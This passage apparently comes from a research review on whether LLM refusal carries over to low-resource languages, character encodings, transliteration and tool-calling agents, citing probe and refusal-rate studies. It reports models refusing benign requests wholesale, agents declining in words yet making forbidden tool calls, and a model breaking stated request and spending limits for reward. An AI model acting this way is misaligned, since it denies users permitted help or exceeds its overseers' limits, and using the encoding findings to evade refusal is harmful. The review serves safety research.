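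There is good behavioral evidence that models use largely the same mechanism to refuse in different languages, and that the English direction controls it. This holds even for the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. But the word "universal" is misleading if it suggests that harmful requests in every language trigger this mechanism, or that a direction computed in any language will control refusal in the others. Developers most need to know whether harmful requests trigger refusal, and removing directions doesn't test this.

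### Moved activations or lost separation

Aziz and colleagues argue that models usually detect harmful requests in low-resource languages but fail to refuse them. They computed a harm direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23 languages. The scores separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model rarely refused. Harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores on average, which is consistent with an offset in those languages' scores.

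An AUROC of 0.85 can still reflect a large loss of separation. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, it corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, compared with 2.9 for an AUROC of 0.98. At an AUROC of 0.85, even the best boundary would misclassify 23% of each group.

Their repair also suggests that an offset is only part of the problem. They trained a classifier on activations from high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests from the target language. While the model ran, they added the harm direction to the activations for requests that the classifier labeled harmful and removed it from the rest. Across the six low-resource languages and three models, the average harm gap rose from 0.34 to 0.55, compared with 0.92 in English. The repair closed about a third of the difference, but it should have closed nearly all of it if the problem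 were only an offset.

The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma 2, the classifier missed the harm in 94% of the cases. In Qwen2.5, it detected the harm in 68% of them, but adding the direction still didn't make the model refuse. A better boundary wouldn't help with those detected requests unless adding the direction also became more effective at causing refusal.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, challenge the claim that recognition of harm survives. The harmless requests in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones, so a probe could separate the groups by topic or style. Balani and Panda trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations of two datasets. One used ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts. The other was XSTest, in which safe questions closely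 resemble unsafe ones. The table gives the AUROC for each:

| Language | Ordinary instructions, Qwen2.5 7B | Look-alikes, Qwen2.5 7B | Look-alikes, Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

Poor translation doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured their overlap with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same, but the AUROC in Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This check could miss some errors, however, because many safe questions in XSTest rely on a harmless second meaning of a violent word. A translation could lose that meaning, and translating it back could still restore the original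 word.

AUROC tended to drop more in languages that the model splits into more tokens per word. Hindi was an exception. Qwen uses slightly more tokens per word for Hindi than for Amharic, but AUROC fell far less for Hindi.

Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades. Their test can't fully establish this because they never retrained the probe on the target languages. The information about harm may have moved to a different direction rather than degraded.

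Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe in each language to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In Llama, Qwen and Aya, these probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for high- and middle-resource languages and for Swahili, but fell close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. The harmless requests had the same structure as the harmful ones but different key phrases, which makes them easier to tell apart from harmful requests than XSTest's look-alikes are. The results still suggest that some of the information an English probe misses in Swahili lies in another direction.

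Refusal rates provide another way to distinguish the causes, because lost separation lowers d′, while an offset or a raised boundary changes only c. The table gives Aziz and colleagues' rates for several cases, with d′ and c calculated from them:

| Model and language | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 92.7% | 0.4% | 0.92 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
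| Llama, Korean | 50.5% | 0.0% | 0.51 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama, Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% | 0.38 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen, English | 89.5% | 0.4% | 0.89 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen, Swahili | 22.9% | 9.0% | 0.14 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | −0.01 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen, Yoruba | 43.5% | 39.8% | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gemma, Swahili | 86.2% | 1.0% | 0.85 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

Values of d′ above 3 are imprecise because they depend on a handful of refusals among 500 harmless requests. A manual check of replies in low-resource languages found that the judge had mislabeled about 7% of the non-refusals as refusals.

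Llama refuses fewer harmful requests in Korean, and the drop seems to come mostly from shifted activations or a higher refusal boundary, which can't be distinguished using refusal rates. The model still almost never refuses harmless requests, and the criterion c rises proportionally much more than the sensitivity d′ falls.

Yoruba is the clearest case of lost separation. Qwen refuses harmless requests in Yoruba about 100 times as often as in English. An offset toward the safe side or a raised boundary could not cause this. Qwen may refuse some of these requests because it doesn't understand them, but that would also be a failure to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The near-chance accuracy of probes in late layers also suggests lost separation, and it is the main evidence for Zulu.

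Swahili is an intermediate case. In Llama and Qwen, harm is still decodable, but its representation has partly moved to another direction, and d′ falls substantially. Gemma refuses nearly as selectively in Swahili as in English, so the failures in the other two models are not inherent to the language.

The separation between harmful and harmless requests is probably lost in Amharic too, since the English probe is close to chance on look-alikes in both models. Qwen's refusal rates of 4% to 5% add little evidence, because the judge's errors alone could account for them. Poor comprehension may also contribute. With the adjusted classifier, Aziz and colleagues detected 84% of the harmful Amharic requests given to Qwen, but more than half of all harmful requests still got no refusal after they added the direction.

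The low separation scores for Bashkir and Tajik suggest that the model doesn't separate harmful from harmless requests in these languages, but such scores can be low even when harm is easy to decode. Measuring refusal rates on harmless requests and training probes on each language would help determine whether a few labeled examples could repair refusal or whether the model needs multilingual safety training.

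## Refusal of encoded text

Encodings that replace characters by a fixed rule are the clearest test of whether theory can predict transfer, because they change only the surface of the text. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the original request exactly, so the correct label stays the same. With translations and pictures the correct label may change, since a translation can lose a double meaning and a picture can leave the user's purpose unclear.

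A classifier that decodes the text and then judges it makes the same mistakes on encoded text as on plain text. If the class H contains such a classifier, the joint error λ is at most twice its error on plain text. But encoded text is easy to distinguish from plain text, so the bound is vacuous even in this case, where a small λ is easiest to justify.

In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that refusal often failed to carry over to encodings that models could read, a failure they called mismatched generalization. Later tests mostly counted refusals of harmful requests. Recent studies have also included harmless requests and tested comprehension separately, and their results change how to interpret a high or low refusal rate.

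### Harmless requests as a control

In the September 2026 study *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching themes. Each model received every request in three forms: as plain text, as plain text inside a template that announces an encoding, and as encoded text inside the same template. The main encoding replaces some letters with look-alike characters. These are the refusal rates without the template-only condition:

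| Model | Harmful: plain | Harmful: encoded | Benign: plain | Benign: encoded | Harm gap: plain | Harm gap: encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The models' refusal rates on harmful requests differ by up to 0.57 in plain text but by only 0.08 under the encoding. Sampling noise alone would typically produce a spread of about 0.04 among four identical models. The harm gap under the encoding, however, ranges from 0.00 to 0.61.

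A forecast that every model would refuse 93% of harmful encoded requests would be off by at most six percentage points for any model, but it wouldn't distinguish a model that recognizes harm from one that refuses everything. Plain-text results don't help much either, because Llama, Qwen and Tülu have nearly the same harm gap in plain text but very different gaps when requests are encoded.

Blanket refusal is therefore a failure of transfer, though a test with only harmful requests would count it as a success. With equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, Llama's error rate rises from 0.09 to 0.50. Mistral's refusal rate on harmful requests more than doubles, but its harm gap doesn't grow. The gap falls from 0.37 to 0.28, which is within the margin of error, while the other three models' gaps clearly shrink.

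A developer might want a model to refuse everything written in look-alike letters, since few people have a legitimate reason to write that way. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this. But a model that refuses everything in a format has not applied what it learned about harm to that format, so its refusals there do not help predict what it will do in formats people commonly use.

The models may also have refused more benign requests because they understood them poorly. To check, Zhang and colleagues asked the models to decode and restate both the harmful and the benign requests. Success rates for the two sets differed by at most 2 percentage points in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and encoding. In the remaining one, Tülu decoded 88% of harmful requests written in look-alike letters and 78% of benign ones. That 10-point gap is too small to explain a 32-point rise in refusals of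 benign requests.

### The template and the characters

The template-only condition shows how much of the change comes from announcing an encoding, before any character has changed. Zhang and colleagues split the loss of harm gap into two parts:

total loss = (plain gap − template gap) + (template gap − encoded gap)

They measured all three conditions in a separate run, so some rates differ slightly from those above. Each cell in the middle columns gives harmful and then benign refusals:

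| Model | Plain | Template only | Encoded | Loss from template | Loss from characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.93 / 0.11 | 0.92 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.96 / 0.16 | 0.98 / 0.46 | 0.93 / 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 / 0.01 | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.91 / 0.64 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

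In Llama, the template causes most of the loss. With the request still in ordinary letters, it raises benign refusals from 10% to 83%. Comparing only plain and encoded text would have made this increase look like an effect of the encoding. In Qwen, the template has almost no effect, and the encoded characters cause the loss.

The split depends on the order of the steps, because no condition used encoded text without the template. Once the template has reduced Llama's gap to 0.16, the characters can't reduce it much further. They might have had a large effect on their own, but this design couldn't have shown it.

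The two refusal rates also help to separate a stricter threshold from a weaker ability to recognize harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth give the standard formulas for the two measures, where H is the refusal rate on harmful requests, F is the rate on benign ones, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In the encoded condition, Qwen, Tülu and Mistral became both stricter and worse at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones. With the usual correction for extreme rates, d′ falls from 2.7 to 1.6 in Qwen, from 2.7 to 1.4 in Tülu and from 1.8 to 1.0 in Mistral. If encoding had only lowered the threshold for refusal, d′ would have stayed the same, and given how many benign requests the models refused, they should have refused about 99% or more of the harmful ones. Qwen refused 88%, Tülu 93% and Mistral 91%.

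Llama's case is ambiguous. A much lower threshold for refusing would put its refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests near 100%, even if the model could still tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the rates reflect this saturation or a real loss of discrimination. A graded measure of refusal might distinguish the two explanations, because it could detect differences between requests that the model always refuses.

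### Another encoding produces a different failure

Zhang and colleagues also tested an encoding that writes the request in styled letters. Llama, Qwen and Tülu could all decode it without error. The table leaves out Mistral because this is the encoding it couldn't read. It compares the two encodings in a further run, again with harmful refusals first:

| Model | Look-alike letters | Styled letters | Harm gap: look-alike | Harm gap: styled |
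|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 / 0.33 | 0.86 / 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.93 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The blanket refusal did not replicate in Llama. With styled letters, Llama refused far fewer harmful and harmless requests, and its small harm gap can't be due to saturation because neither rate is near 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that losing the gap depends on the combination of model and encoding and is not a general effect of encodings. They separated the effects of template and characters only for look-alike letters, so the reason for the difference is still unknown.

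Tülu's results show why forecasting the harm gap alone isn't enough to predict refusal. Its gap is almost the same under both encodings, and so is d′, at about 1.4. But c is −0.7 with look-alike letters, where the model is overcautious, and +0.8 with styled letters, where it is lax.

Only these two of the seven encodings passed the study's checks on more than one model. The checks required that the model could read the encoding and that replies merely repeating the prompt didn't distort the harm gap. Encodings with larger harm gaps failed somewhat more often, so the selection may favor encodings where models are poor at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

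### What changed across the training pipeline

The four models differ in too many ways to show what causes these differences. Tülu 3 allows a better comparison, because Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published versions of the model from successive stages of training on the same base model. The stages follow the same order as Olmo 3's: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization on pairs of replies, and reinforcement learning, which here rewards answers only if a program can verify them. Zhang and colleagues tested all three versions with look-alike letters:

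| After which stage | Plain: harmful / benign | Harm gap | Encoded: harmful / benign | Harm gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.00 / 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.99 / 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Preference optimization | 0.96 / 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.96 / 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.94 / 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

From the first version to the last, training raised the harm gap about as much under the encoding (0.26) as in plain text (0.25), so the shortfall under the encoding hardly changed. Refusal of harmful encoded requests fell by five out of 100 over the same period, which could be chance. A test without benign requests would therefore have shown no improvement, or a slight decline.

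Signal detection measures suggest that most of the improvement came from a more lenient threshold. In plain text, c rises from −1.2 to −0.4 while d′ stays at 2.7. Under the encoding, c rises from −1.5 to −0.7, and d′ only from 1.4 to 1.6. The d′ values are rough because the models refuse nearly all harmful requests. Still, training mainly reduced refusals of benign requests, and there is little sign that it taught the model to distinguish harmful from benign requests better in either channel.

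Zhang and colleagues at first measured only the encoded requests. They saw refusals of benign requests fall from one training stage to the next and concluded that training was repairing the effect of the encoding. They withdrew the claim after finding a similar fall for plain-text requests.

### Refusals, echoes and off-topic replies

The judge in this study also counted a reply as a refusal if it just repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. Two other models labeled a sample of 200 replies. Of the replies the judge had counted as refusals, one model put 63% in these categories and the other put 49%. For look-alike letters, removing the repetitions barely changed the harm gaps. But the figures still include irrelevant replies, so some of the "blanket refusal" may be the model answering a different question.

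How much this can matter is clear from a November 2026 study of ten open models. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, rewrote 200 harmful requests per language in three ways and counted off-topic replies separately from refusals:

| Rewriting | Refused before | Refused after | Off topic after | Refused or off topic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic in Latin letters | 93.2% | 25.4% | 64.2% | 89.6% |
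| Hindi in Latin letters | 92.5% | 31.8% | 57.5% | 89.3% |
| English with substituted characters | 98.0% | 47.8% | 51.8% | 99.6% |

Refusal collapsed under Bin Safi's definition but would have stayed near 90% or higher under the broader definition that Zhang and colleagues used. Most of the lost refusals were replaced by text about something else, which neither figure shows on its own.

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) found a similar pattern in five small models. Under the heaviest encoding, the share of replies that showed the model had failed to understand the request rose from 0.3% to 65.6%. Of 343 requests that had received a harmful answer in plain text, 299 now received a reply of this kind and only 34 received a safe response. Counting only harmful answers would have made the models look much safer. The size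 of the effect is uncertain, because the judge reported failures to understand more often than a human annotator did, and the study included no benign requests for comparison.

### Understanding on demand

Bin Safi found that models could often read a rewritten request even when an off-topic reply suggested otherwise. Bin Safi gave each model a rewritten request with four similar candidate meanings and took its choice from the probabilities of the four answer letters. The models wrote no reply, so they could not refuse. Qwen3-4B chose the right meaning for 78.5% of the Arabic requests written in Latin letters, compared with 25% by guessing. It refused only 5% of such requests, compared with 94% in Arabic script.

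Across the valid tests, models refused only 18% of the requests they had correctly identified when asked, and 8% of the others. When Bin Safi asked them to convert the text to its usual script first and then answer it, refusals increased in 11 of 15 cases. The models could therefore recover enough information to refuse, but often didn't use it in an ordinary reply.

Across the ten models, refusal of harmful Arabic requests written in Latin letters had a correlation of 0.96 with how often the models responded to the content of harmless ones. Sending only harmless requests might therefore help a developer predict refusal in a new form of writing. But ten models is a small sample, and the relationship would fail for a model that refuses harmless requests as readily as harmful ones, as Llama did in the look-alike test.

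### A withdrawn explanation and the open question

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their models still recognized harm in encoded text. They trained a probe on the plain-text requests and applied it to the encoded versions without retraining it. The probe separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly in all four models. This seemed to show that the models still recognized harm but failed to act on it.

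However, the probe had been trained on the plain form of every request. If a model can decode a request, the encoded version may have an activation close to that of the original. The probe can then match the two and give the label it learned for the original, without detecting harm. Zhang and colleagues withdrew the result after testing the probe only on requests it had not been trained on in either form. The AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, lower than for unseen plain-text requests.

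Their earlier control could not catch this error because it checked the probe on encodings that the models couldn't read. A request encoded that way has little resemblance to its original, so the probe can't recognize it. The same error could occur in any study that trains a probe on typed requests and tests it on translations or recordings of those requests.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this leak in two guard models, which label prompts as safe or unsafe but don't answer them. Testing on unseen requests lowered the highest AUROC from 0.985 to 0.845. For one encoding, the corrected probe still detected harm in some requests that the guards labeled safe. The template alone had little effect on either guard, unlike on Llama.

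Experiments that change activations also give mixed results. Bin Safi removed the refusal direction computed from text in the original script while models processed rewritten requests that they normally refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, this eliminated all 17 refusals of Arabic in Latin letters but only 12 of 41 refusals of English with substituted characters, which the model reads much better. So some refusals of readable rewritten text seem to depend on something other than the usual direction. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) found that a substitution cipher greatly weakened the harm signal at the layer that normally triggers refusal, and that a related signal appeared in later layers of one model.

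Researchers don't yet know whether encoding weakens a model's recognition of harm or whether the model still recognizes harm but doesn't use that recognition when deciding whether to refuse. The corrected probe results suggest weaker recognition, but Zhang and colleagues consider 100 requests of each kind too few to be conclusive. Bin Safi's multiple-choice test shows that a model can identify the meaning when asked for it, but doesn't prove that the same information is present when the model decides whether to refuse. Answering the question will require testing a probe on unseen requests, and also restoring the harm signal to measure whether the model resumes refusing harmful requests without refusing more benign ones.

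## Refusal when the model can call tools

A tool is a function that software runs when a model calls it, such as one that sends an email or searches a database. Developers describe each tool in the prompt, usually with a schema, which is a structured list of the tool's name, purpose and inputs. The model calls the tool by writing its name and inputs in a fixed format.

A model with tools gets the same typed request with more text around it, whereas it can misread an encoded request or mishear a recorded one. But to refuse, it has to withhold the tool call as well as decline in words. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found cases in all six models tested where the reply declined a harmful request but the model made the forbidden call anyway. Even under system prompts that stressed safety, 219 such cases remained. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM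 Agents* (Yu, 2026) tested two models on simulated financial transactions. Both followed the rules perfectly in text, but with tools they broke the same rules in up to 85% of cases.

A low rate of unsafe calls can also be misleading, because the model may rarely call tools at all. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Command R 7B made unsafe calls on 11% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the five models. But it called no tools on the other 89%, so all of its calls on harmful requests were unsafe.

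### Which part of the tool setting lowers refusal

In September 2026, Rodríguez and colleagues separated the effects of describing a model as an agent, showing it tools and telling it to use them. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark that pairs each task with the tools it needs, and gave eight open models five versions of each:

1. Chat: the prompt lists no tools and asks for an answer in prose.
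2. Agent description: the system prompt also describes the model as an autonomous assistant and encourages tool calls, but there are still no tools.
3. Tools visible: the prompt lists the tools for the task and seven general ones. It still asks for prose, and the system prompt no longer encourages calls.
4. Calls encouraged: the same as version 3, with the encouragement restored.
5. Calls instructed: the prompt tells the model to carry out the task with the tools.

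The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused:

| Model | Chat | Agent description | Tools visible | Calls encouraged | Calls instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
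| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

Refusal fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points across the models from chat to instructed calls. The agent description contributed little to this drop, and its two largest effects were increases in refusal. Refusal fell in every model once the tools were visible. By version 4, 35% to 88% of each model's total drop had already occurred, although the prompt still asked for prose. Refusal in chat predicted refusal with instructed calls poorly. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b both refused nearly everything in chat, but with instructed calls one refused 29.5% and the other 79.4%.

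The columns measure refusal differently. A judge model labeled the chat replies, but for the tool versions, Rodríguez and colleagues checked whether the model had called a tool needed for the harmful task. That check would miss a harmful answer in prose, so the two middle tool columns may overstate refusal.

The study also gives no refusal rates for benign requests with tools. In chat, the models refused 23% to 61% of them, so part of the drop could be a welcome reduction in overcaution. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which also used AgentHarm, suggests that reduced overcaution isn't the main explanation. With tools, Llama 3.1 8B refused 5.0% of harmful requests and Qwen3-8B refused 11.3%, so their harm gaps were at most 0.05 and 0.11. Both models had gaps of about 0.6 in Rodríguez and colleagues' chat condition. The comparison is rough because different prompts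 gave quite different refusal rates in the two studies.

Refusal also dropped on tasks that weren't openly harmful. In 250 scenarios where the system prompt forbade sharing private information about other people, Llama 3.1 8B refused to share it 99.6% of the time in chat and 0.4% of the time with tools. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 34.0% and 29.6%, which is not a significant difference.

### Harm stays decodable, but refusal requires a higher score

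Rodríguez and colleagues computed one harm direction from chat prompts and another from tool prompts, then tested each on the other kind of prompt. The AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.94, so harmful requests still tended to score higher than benign ones.

They then compared how often models refused in chat and with tools at equal harm scores. In chat, models refused most harmful requests whatever the score, but with tools they answered low-scoring requests and began refusing only at much higher scores. In all eight models, the score at which the model refused half of the requests was higher with tools than in chat. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools. This matches the raised boundary in case (c) of the earlier example.

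A developer who compared only the harm representations would miss this change. The chat direction worked best on tool prompts in Qwen3-32B, with an AUROC of 0.913, but that model's refusal rate fell by 67 points. It worked worst in gpt-oss-20b, with an AUROC of 0.758, where refusal fell by 20 points. Across the eight models, the correlation between this AUROC and the relative drop in refusal was only 0.17.

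Harm scores were also lower with tools for 81% to 100% of requests in the seven models other than gpt-oss-20b. Activations moved about as far along random directions, so Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the shift isn't specific to harm. A general shift can still reduce refusal if it lowers the score that later layers respond to. Comparing requests with equal scores removes this effect, but a large difference in refusal remained.

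How far the boundary moves is less certain. In five models, no harmful request scored low enough for chat refusal to fall to half, so the chat boundary lies below the observed scores. Equal scores in the two channels may also not mean equally strong recognition of harm, because the chat and tool directions had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71, while directions from two halves of the same channel's requests had similarities of at least 0.94.

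### Whether recognition of harm weakens too

Pan and colleagues put more of the blame on recognition. They rewrote 400 harmful tool requests as benign ones with as few changes as possible, computed a refusal direction in chat, and applied it as they added parts of the tool setting. These are the AUROCs:

| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
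| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| General tool instructions added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool schemas added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Schemas rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Schemas filled with invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Most of the drop in refusals came when the tool schemas were added. Describing the same tools in plain text restored many of the refusals, but replacing the words in the schemas with meaningless ones did not. The format therefore seems to matter more than what the tools do. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to treat a schema as a cue to act.

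The two studies' measurements agree more closely than their conclusions. In Rodríguez and colleagues' data for Llama 3.1 8B, the chat direction's AUROC fell from 0.947 in chat to 0.809 with tools, which corresponds to a fall in d′ from 2.3 to 1.2 if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread. The direction computed from tool prompts reached 0.892, or a d′ of about 1.7. So in this model, some of the information about harm had moved to another direction and some was probably lost, in addition to any change in the boundary.

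Pan and colleagues also tested whether the format affects behavior. They had each of four models judge a request using plain-text tool descriptions, and allowed calls with the original schemas only if the model judged the request safe. Average refusal of harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. When the judging step used the schemas instead, refusal reached 45.0%, so the extra check explains only part of the gain. However, their accuracy figures imply that correct handling of benign requests fell from 98.0% to 88.6%.

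*Behavior Beyond Text* describes an intervention that could distinguish an offset from other causes. When a model had made an unsafe call, the researchers reset its position along the refusal direction to the value from the matching chat request. If an offset were the only problem, this should have restored refusal. It stopped 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma 3 27B, mostly because the model then made no call at all. Something else, such as a raised boundary, therefore probably contributes in most of the models. The evidence is weak for Qwen3-14B because removing the direction increased refusal in chat, so the direction may not measure that model's tendency to refuse.

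*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the raised boundary. The instructions and tool descriptions around a request give the model a default tendency to call a tool, and the meaning of the request can suppress that tendency. A harm signal strong enough for refusal in chat might be too weak to overcome it.

### Why safe behavior may be harder to generalize

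These studies compare the same requests with and without tools, but an agent also meets tasks that its developers never trained it on. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behavior is inherently harder to extend to new tasks than the ability to do them. They prove a version of this for linear control, where a controller repeatedly chooses an action u from the current state x:

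next state = Ax + Bu + Dw

reward = −xᵀQx − uᵀRu

Here w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The matrix Q defines the task by setting which deviations from zero are penalized, and R sets the penalty for acting. For each task, one controller maximizes the expected reward, and another maximizes the reward under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. Slutzky and colleagues call the second one safe. Both choose u = K(Q)x, with different functions K.

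They compare how sensitive the two functions are to the task, using the Lipschitz constant L. This is the largest possible ratio of the change in K(Q) to the change in Q. If L is large, the right controller for a new task may differ greatly from the right one for a similar training task, so examples are less informative. Under certain conditions, they prove that

L(safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × L(unsafe)

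where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how A, B and R line up.

In one dimension α is 1, and if B and R are also 1, the coefficient is 1/(6‖A‖). When ‖A‖ is 0.01, so the state fades almost immediately, the safe controller must be at least 16.7 times as sensitive. When ‖A‖ is 0.2, the coefficient is 0.83, and the theorem no longer shows that the safe controller is more sensitive. But in simulations, the estimated sensitivity was consistently higher for the safe controller, even where the theorem's conditions failed.

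Slutzky and colleagues also trained agents to imitate a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The table gives the imitation errors, which are comparable only within a setting:

| Setting | Teacher | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids marked regions | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Language model doing office tasks | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
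| Language model doing office tasks | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The language model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, learned to manage customer records by imitating GPT-5.2's actions. Its errors on the training tasks were similar with both teachers, but on new tasks it imitated the safe teacher much less accurately than the other.

Linear control resembles refusal in that the safe action depends on the task. Sending a customer's file may be right for one request and wrong for another. But the differences are large. Refusal is a yes-or-no decision, and a function that jumps between two values has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theorem could at most describe a continuous score behind the decision. Safety in the theorem means coping with disturbances while doing the task, whereas refusal means not doing it. A rule that refuses everything doesn't depend on the task, so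 it would generalize perfectly. Generalizing is difficult only for an agent that must also be useful. The theorem also covers only changes of task within one system, not a switch from chat to tools.

### Restraint under new permissions

Evidence from November 2026 shows that learned restraint can carry over well to similar tasks. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B on tasks with stated limits. In one type of task, the model had to complete computing jobs within a limit on external requests. It could earn a higher reward by exceeding the limit, because it then got more real work done. Shen trained one version on this reward alone and another with a one-point penalty for any violation.

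Shen tested both on 24 new tasks with different allowances and a second wording of the rules. The count covers only violations that earned more than any permitted strategy could:

| Rule | Attempts | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One total allowance | 288 | 10 | 135 | 1 |
| Separate allowance for each account | 96 | 15 | 75 | 3 |

The rule in the second row was new to the models, which had trained only with a single total. The version trained with the penalty still mostly followed it, although 15 of its 96 attempts broke the rule, counting both profitable and unprofitable violations. When the rules allowed more requests per account, this version used the extra allowance in 94 of 96 attempts and completed nearly as much work as the version without the penalty, so it hadn't simply learned to do less.

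Transfer to a different kind of task was less consistent. After training only on repairing and certifying software, the version with the penalty broke spending limits in 39 of 62 attempts, as often as the original model. The version without the penalty broke them in 46. But training on resource limits helped when approval rules changed partway through a job, where the model finished without a violation in 57 of 64 attempts, compared with 43 before training.

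These results are compatible with Slutzky and colleagues' argument, because a sensitive function can still change little between very similar tasks. Rewording a permission or dividing it among accounts leaves most of the task the same. The training also differed. Shen's model learned from the consequences of its own actions, while Slutzky and colleagues' agents imitated a teacher. Shen tested one small model on whether it kept to limits written in the prompt, so the experiments don't show whether refusal of harmful requests would also carry over.

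## Forecasting refusal from activations

A developer who adds speech or tools to a chat model could test refusal directly by sending thousands of requests in the new channel and judging the replies. Collecting activations only requires running the model over each prompt, which took about 1.2% of the time needed to generate a reply and have another model judge it in *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

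A forecast from activations is worth making only if it beats two simple alternatives: assuming that refusal rates will be the same as for typed text, and testing a few dozen requests. The proxy distance can't do this because it is close to its maximum for almost any new channel. Researchers have proposed several other measurements, mostly to predict things besides refusal.

### Sentence retrieval between languages

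If a model represents meaning the same way across languages, a sentence and its translation should have similar activations. Sentence retrieval accuracy measures this. For each sentence in another language, the researcher finds the English sentence with the closest activation and counts how often it is the correct translation.

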